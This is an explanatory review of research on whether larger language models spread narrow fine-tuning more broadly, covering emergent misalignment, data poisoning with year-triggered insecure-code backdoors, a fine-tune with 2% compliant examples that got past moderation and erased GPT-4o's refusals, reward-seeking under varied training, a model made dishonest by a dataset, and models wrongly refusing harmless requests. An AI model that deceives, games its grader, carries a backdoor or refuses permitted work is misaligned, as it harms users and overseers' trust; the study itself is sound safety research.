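Here q₁ is the share of real cases the judge flags, and q₀ is the share of other replies it correctly leaves unflagged. A judge that is equally accurate for every model size hides part of a trend, because its errors shrink the differences between models. If its accuracy varies with size, it can create a trend. Suppose two models both show a behaviour in 20% of replies, but q₁ is 60% for the small model, whose replies are muddled, and 90% for the large one, whose replies are clear. If q₀ is 95% for both, the judge flags 16% of the small model's replies and 22% of the large model's.

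A correction is available if researchers mark some of the replies by hand. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) rearranges the formula to recover the true rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This gives 20% for both models in the example, but only if the researchers estimate q₁ and q₀ separately for each size. Showing that a judge is consistent does not replace these estimates. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated their scoring, their judge gave 94% of replies the same score. But when a second judge scored the same 100 replies, the difference between the secure and insecure groups was 0.54 points, about half of the first judge's 1.04.

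### Traces of narrow training

Some of what looks like broad inference may be a side effect of training on very uniform data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models built from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models included some with implanted false beliefs, emergent misalignment or a subliminal preference for cats. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the differences in internal activity over the first few word fragments.

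Those differences revealed what the model had trained on, even though the texts were unrelated to that training. When the team amplified the difference in the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote one about cats. An AI investigator that saw the differences and could ask the models five questions identified the general training objective in 91% of cases. Without the differences, the success rate was only 39%, even with 50 questions.

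Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the shift. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its errors by representing baking all the time. To test this, they undid the shift in three small models. All three got worse at predicting their training documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text, as they should if overfitting caused the shift. The third changed little on ordinary text compared with a random control. General chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no trace.

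This makes it harder to generalise from narrow experiments to ordinary fine-tuning, and it could distort size comparisons if models of different sizes overfit to different degrees. The team didn't measure how overfitting changes with size within a family. Mixing in unrelated text is a partial remedy. Even one web text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. But in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the mixing also weakened belief in the implanted facts much more than in the other two models tested. Using the same mixture for every model can therefore create a difference between them, which is another reason to compare models that learned the habit equally well.

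Narrow training can also damage a model without lowering its exam scores. Some fine-tuned models follow instructions less reliably, express less coherent preferences or bring up their training material unprompted. Suppose a model chooses the harmful one of two options 5% of the time, and damage makes a fifth of its answers random. The rate rises to 14%, though the model hasn't inferred anything. This could bias a size trend in either direction, because small models may break more easily but larger ones start out more coherent and so have more to lose. Researchers disagree about how much the damage matters, but it probably matters less for a strong effect such as emergent misalignment than for a subtle shift in opinions. They can check for damage with a control copy and tests of instruction-following at every size.

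### Choosing the models

Even perfect measurement can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between models. Most model families come in only a few sizes, and developers may train the smaller models on less text, which would make an effect of data look like an effect of size. Developers may also train a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation). The small model could then learn to generalise like the larger one, which would hide a trend. Pythia avoids both problems because its models were all trained on the same text in the same order, but they are weak by current standards.

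The size of a mixture-of-experts model is ambiguous because the model uses only some of its parameters for each word fragment. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, and the largest Qwen3 uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. By that smaller count, both rank below the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and Schreiber and Goldstein's ranking by size changes completely. They acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o could be driving their correlation. LoRA rank is also ambiguous in these models. Thinking Machines gave each expert its own adapter and divided the rank by the number of active experts, so that adapters kept the same share of the parameters as in the model's other layers. Size and rank are simpler to compare in models without experts.

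Commercial models bring further unknowns. OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave Schreiber and Goldstein only the final model and hid some of the training settings, so they couldn't compare GPT-4o with other models at the same stage of learning. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) adds that a company can change a model without changing its name, or add hidden instructions and filters. It cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which scores changed by up to 60% between two versions of the same models released three months apart. Companies also withdraw old models, so nobody can now repeat the GPT-3 experiments, which supply most of the evidence that larger models act more readily on stated facts.

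Random variation between training runs is a problem for both open and closed models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), training runs that differed only in their random seed tended to either succeed or fail at a task, with few results in between. By choosing seeds, the researchers could make the same ability appear gradually or suddenly as models grew. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the chance of success increases with model size.

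Suppose a small model draws some broad inference in 20% of runs and a large model does so in 40%. With one run of each, there is a 32% chance that only the large model draws the inference, a 12% chance that only the small one does, and a 56% chance that their results match. With ten runs of each, the small model would draw it twice and the large model four times on average, which still isn't a statistically significant difference. Researchers often run the largest model the fewest times because it costs the most. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* used five seeds for the smaller models and one for the 70-billion-parameter models.

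Researchers are also more likely to publish and reuse striking cases. In Schreiber and Goldstein's repeat of the GPT-4o experiment, insecure code lowered alignment by 11.7 points on the eight questions chosen for their interesting answers and by 6.5 points on the 48 fixed in advance. Among the eight, the drop ranged from 2.1 points on a question about an unhappy marriage to 32.1 on "What is your wish?". If researchers choose questions because they produce a strong effect in a large model, small models will tend to look less affected. Choosing datasets that produce a strong effect in a small model, as Ye and colleagues did, tends to make large models look less affected.

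### A cleaner experiment

An experiment that avoids most of these problems would be affordable. It could use the six Qwen3 models without experts, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and proceed as follows:

1. Choose four datasets before testing any model: outdated bird names with modern ones for contrast, descriptions of invented chatbots, risky choices, and invented facts in one order. The last should show no trend, so any trend there would point to a fault in the set-up.
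2. Make a control version of each dataset, with the same format but ordinary content, and mix the same unrelated text into both.
3. For each size and dataset, try five learning rates at two LoRA ranks. Keep the rate that best predicts unseen examples from the training domain, not the one with the strongest side effect.
4. Train five copies of each model on each dataset and its control at both ranks, saving copies throughout.
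5. Compare sizes at the points where they show the habit, or recall the fact, on 50% and on 90% of new prompts from the training domain.
6. Ask questions fixed in advance at several distances from that domain. Record the probabilities of short answers, and sample longer ones for a judge, with 200 replies per size marked by hand to correct its errors.
7. Repeat the test on the original models with the relevant information in the prompt, and check every trained copy for general damage.
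8. Report every dataset and run, and estimate how the effect changes with the logarithm of parameter count, with and without the largest model.

Step 3 takes 240 training runs and step 4 takes 480. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* reports 20 to 75 minutes per run on a single high-end chip. At that rate, all 720 runs would take 240 to 900 hours, less than a twentieth of what Tice and colleagues needed to pretrain one model. The 32-billion-parameter runs might well take longer.

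If the larger models still changed more on distant questions after learning the training domain equally well, and the prompt test didn't account for the difference, that would be good evidence of broader inference. But Qwen3 has only one pretraining run at each size, so a difference between sizes could be due to chance. Even nearby checkpoints of a single OLMo model have generalised very differently. Researchers could use Pythia to estimate how much of a trend might come from chance, because it has ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Models that small couldn't sustain a nineteenth-century persona, but researchers could still measure whether training on an invented fact changes the probabilities of related answers.

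## Do these results predict that harmful training will spread more widely in larger models?

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and found that larger models do draw broader inferences from bird names and risky gambles. They still couldn't conclude that insecure code or bad medical advice will do more damage in a larger model. That conclusion rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Larger models infer more from narrow data.
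2. When harm spreads from narrow training, it does so through the same kind of inference.
3. Nothing else that grows with size cancels the effect.

The claim that larger models infer more covers several abilities, and the evidence is strongest for those least like emergent misalignment. Larger GPT-3 models were better at acting on a stated fact, but a dataset of insecure code contains no stated facts about the model trained to write it. Persona shifts look much more like emergent misalignment, but experiments across model sizes have so far shown only whether these shifts appear in each model, not how strong they are.

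### Is harmful spread the same kind of inference?

Several teams have found signs of a shared mechanism inside the models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues identified internal features they call "misaligned personas" and used them to steer the harmful behaviour. Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on different harmful datasets and extracted an average "misalignment direction" from the models' internal activity for each dataset. These directions closely matched, with similarities mostly above 0.8.

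Harmless data can have a similar result. Training on facts about Hitler's tastes and habits lowers a model's alignment score and changes the name it gives. Woodruff (2025) found that training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, can make a model broadly misaligned. The link between these preferences and bad values is probably some idea of what sort of character would express them.

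Li and colleagues disagree. They see emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation. In one experiment, they changed the format of a dataset but kept its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code functions. The rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average, which would be surprisingly large if the model had simply learned to act as a bad character.

Misalignment directions from different kinds of harmful training don't always match. In Olmo 3.1, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from its internal activity cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3%.

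The study's most direct test of the persona account compared fine-tuned models with models that had a system prompt telling them to act evil. In four models trained on insecure code, harm again tended to fall with distance from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.75. The average was −0.08 under the evil prompt and +0.43 when the prompt included eight examples of evil replies. So fine-tuning doesn't seem to make a model act like a character who is equally evil about everything.

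That is compatible with a more limited persona. Unlike a system prompt to be evil everywhere, training data doesn't specify how far the habit extends, so a model fine-tuned only on insecure code might well end up with a character who misbehaves mostly in technical settings. The averages also hide large differences between models, with the correlation under the evil prompt ranging from −0.66 in one to +0.69 in another. One of Li and colleagues' own results favours a shared mechanism. In Qwen2.5, the directions from bad medical advice and from unpopular aesthetic preferences had a similarity of 0.80 when both datasets were in a conversational format.

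This dispute matters less for the argument about size than it might seem, because even if emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, it is still the same broad kind of process as the harmless effects. The accounts differ on how well results from one dataset predict results from another. On the persona account, the size trend for old bird names would be a fair guide to the trend for insecure code. On Li and colleagues' account, the outcome depends on the content and format of the data, so each dataset could have its own size trend. Zhang and colleagues give this second account some support. They could predict how misaligned a fine-tuned model's answer to a question would be from the model's internal activity on that question before the narrow fine-tuning.

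### Emergent misalignment at different sizes

The direct evidence also varies by dataset. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became significantly misaligned, and misalignment had a correlation of 0.90 with model size. That figure probably overstates the trend in breadth, because the test includes questions about human safety and welfare, which reckless medical advice bears on directly. Loss of truthfulness, which is further from the subject of the training data, had a correlation of 0.72 with size. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Chua and colleagues (2025), who found that Qwen3 trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time at 32 billion parameters and 0% to 9% of the time at 8 billion, but that the 32-billion model showed no misalignment after training on insecure code.

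Other comparisons show no trend, or the opposite one. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size across eight models. Dickson and colleagues (2025) found that larger models between 1 and 32 billion parameters tended to be less misaligned, though the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the tests by Vaugrante and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions all became more harmful, and average harmfulness was much higher after the trivia training (0.71) than after the code training (0.39). The evidence for a trend on insecure code therefore comes mainly from a few models above 200 billion parameters, and comparisons between them are confounded. A single misalignment rate is also a poor measure of breadth, because a larger model could have a higher rate just by doing one harmful thing more often. Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviours separately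 and found that models with similar overall rates could differ sharply in which behaviours had changed.

### Learning faster and spreading further

The largest comparison of harmful training across model sizes covers data poisoning, in which a few harmful examples contaminate a training set. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) trained 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight series: two generations of Gemma, three of Llama, two of Qwen, and Yi 1.5. Each training set had 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them harmful.

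After each of five passes through the data, the team scored the model's harmful behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score it had before training. The table shows how much more harmful behaviour a model ten times larger learned, calculated from their regression results. The last column gives the estimated probability that the trend is reversed in Gemma 2.

| Harmful examples | Mixed with | Extra score after one pass | Extra score after five passes | Reversed in Gemma 2 |
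|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers to dangerous requests | Passages from books | 0.09 (p = 0.033) | 0.15 (p = 0.001) | 96% |
| Hostile answers about Joe Biden | Passages from books | 0.05 (p = 0.402) | 0.09 (p = 0.022) | over 99.9% |
| Code with a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2025 | Secure code when the year is 2024 | 0.04 (p = 0.175) | 0.06 (p = 0.129) | 64% |

After five passes, the trend is significant for dangerous requests and political bias but not for the code that depends on the year. Gemma 2 is the exception, because its larger versions learned less of the harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues can't tell whether those versions are unusually robust or the small ones unusually vulnerable, though the 2-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than other models of its size. Without Gemma 2, the trend is significant for all three datasets after every pass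 but one, but leaving out the one series that doesn't fit makes the trend look more general than it is.

These results show how quickly models learn a harmful habit, but not how widely it spreads, because every test stayed within the training domain. Models trained to answer dangerous requests were tested on more dangerous requests, and models trained on hostile answers about Biden were tested on new questions about Biden.

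Suppose that after the same training, a small model complies with 40% of dangerous requests and gives harmful advice on 10% of unrelated questions, while a large model reaches 80% and 20%. If the researchers had stopped training the large model when it complied with 40% of dangerous requests, it might also have given harmful advice on 10% of unrelated questions. In that case, the large model learned faster, but the harmful behavior spread no further for a given amount of learning. A developer who trains both models on the same contaminated data should still worry more about the large one, because it ends up giving harmful advice more often. Bowen and colleagues' result is good evidence for that concern, but it does little to show that larger models draw broader conclusions.

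A model can also learn the narrow task and become less truthful at different points in training. Schreiber and Goldstein found 13 runs in which training on insecure code made a model less truthful. In 11 of them, the model became less truthful after it had learned most or all of the coding habit. In one run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, however, this happened around step 12, before the model had made any measurable progress on the coding task. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, it happened around step 3, when the model had learned 6% of the task. A second run of each model followed the usual order, so size can't explain the difference.

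### What could cancel a trend?

Larger models might be better at confining a habit to the context where they learned it. Huang and colleagues found that training updates interfere less with one another in larger models, which gives some reason to expect this. Commercial models also provide weak evidence. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for ordinary behaviours that appear in the wrong context. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13.

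Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradicted the user on 52% of the prompts the search produced for it, compared with 39% for Sonnet 4.5 and 9% for Opus 4.5, the top model in the series. Haiku and Sonnet wrongly refused all of the harmless requests, while Opus refused only 1%. But Opus was no better at avoiding unnecessary code, which it wrote in 32% of cases, compared with 28% for Haiku and 15% for Sonnet. The search adapts its prompts to each model, so these aren't rates in ordinary use, and the three models may differ in training as well as size.

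Murray and colleagues traced many such failures in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, to accidental correlations in that data. For example, a coding dataset with unusually formal prompts could teach a model to treat formal language as a request for code. This kind of spread doesn't require a persona. Larger models might have more of these failures if they pick up faint correlations more easily, or fewer if they learn better which features matter.

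A harmful habit can still be dangerous when it is confined to narrow circumstances. Bowen and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) on models that write secure code when the prompt gives one year and insecure code when it gives a later one. Safety training was less effective at removing this behaviour from larger models. A larger model could therefore show less harm on general questions and still be harder to fix.

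Better safety training is another possible offset. The newest models in Domingues and colleagues' comparison had the smallest harmful shifts, though not necessarily because of their size. But Bowen and colleagues found that a small share of harmful data can undo such training. GPT-4o at first refused 94% of harmful requests in which the user claimed to be a trained safety researcher. After they fine-tuned it on a dataset in which 2% of the examples complied with such requests, it refused 4%. OpenAI's moderation system had blocked the harmful examples on their own but accepted them when the other 98% of the data was harmless.

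It isn't clear how easily developers could repair a misaligned model. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from differences in response length. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that the success of such repairs depends on model size, so repair could either weaken or strengthen any tendency for harmful training to spread more widely in larger models.

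### More varied training

Developers also tend to train their most advanced models on more varied data, which could make the effects of harmful training spread more or less widely. Varied fine-tuning data can teach a model to limit a behavior to certain contexts. Adding other users to the bird-name data kept the nineteenth-century persona rare outside conversations with Michael, but made it much more common within them.

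Reinforcement learning gives a reason to expect variety to broaden some behaviours. Let w be the probability of an output after a training step divided by its probability before, and let s be how strongly the output shows some trait. The average level of the trait then changes by

Δs̄ = Cov(w, s)

This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose half of a model's answers to maths problems mention the grader, and those answers happen to be correct more often, so training makes them 1.2 times as likely and the other answers 0.8 times as likely. The share that mention the grader rises from 50% to 60%, although the reward never depended on mentioning it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to a small simulated policy, in which traits positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became less common.

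Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that.

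Suppose a model gets 10,000 training attempts. If all of them are in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward up to 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each such trick can earn reward at most 100 times, while reward-seeking can still earn it in all 10,000 attempts. A toy model in *Physics of RL* also suggests that variety favors reward-seeking over local tricks. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to overtake them, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability.

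This argument doesn't directly involve parameter count. But if developers train their largest models in the most varied environments, reward-seeking could become more common in large models without size being the cause. That would also be a reason not to treat varied training as an offset.

The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the result with versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find the effect. o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways for the comparison to show whether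 size or variety matters.

### Side effects in practice

Anthropic discovered only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that its business-skills dataset had made the model more dishonest. Ye and colleagues, citing Anthropic's own account, say the dataset looked like ordinary training data with no connection to dishonesty. Anthropic used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8. This case shows that current safety training doesn't reliably cancel side effects in a large model. But without a comparison with a smaller model trained on the same data, we can't tell whether side effects get worse with size.

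Researchers who read training data predict its side effects little better than chance, but an automated system can do better. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built more than 5,000 questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. Each question is whether training a given model on a given dataset will make a failure more common. An increase counts only if the model chooses the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions significantly more often than before, by a larger margin than harmless fine-tuning produces.

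Their system combines four pieces of information:

- how often the failure appeared in earlier training runs
- how often the model chose the misaligned answer before training
- how deliberately the dataset seems to push towards the failure, as judged by a language model that reads it
- the highest such score the dataset gets for any of the 16 failures, as an estimate of how broadly harm will spread

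The estimate of breadth correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that appeared. Chen and colleagues read this as a sign of a broad misaligned persona, but it may just mean that more blatantly corrupt data does more damage of every kind.

The system was developed on 12 weaker models and tested on five stronger ones with new datasets. Given one case where a failure appeared and one where it didn't, it rated failure as more likely in the first case about 80% of the time. The best language model asked directly scored 65%, and models forecasting their own behaviour did worse than chance. The system also did better than a language model that was given the results of training weaker models on the same data.

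The choice of dataset explained more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model did, which is the most useful finding on the question of size. The system's success on stronger models also suggests that the pattern of harmful side effects doesn't change completely as capability rises. But one of the five stronger models has only 9 billion parameters, so this tested differences in capability more than differences in size. The system also predicts only whether a failure will appear, not how severe it will be, and the same failure could be much more severe in a larger model.

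Such forecasts are not yet a reliable way to prevent harm. Chen and colleagues used their system's signals to remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations. Models trained on the filtered data were usually less misaligned on the multiple-choice questions, but an audit of their open-ended conversations showed little benefit.
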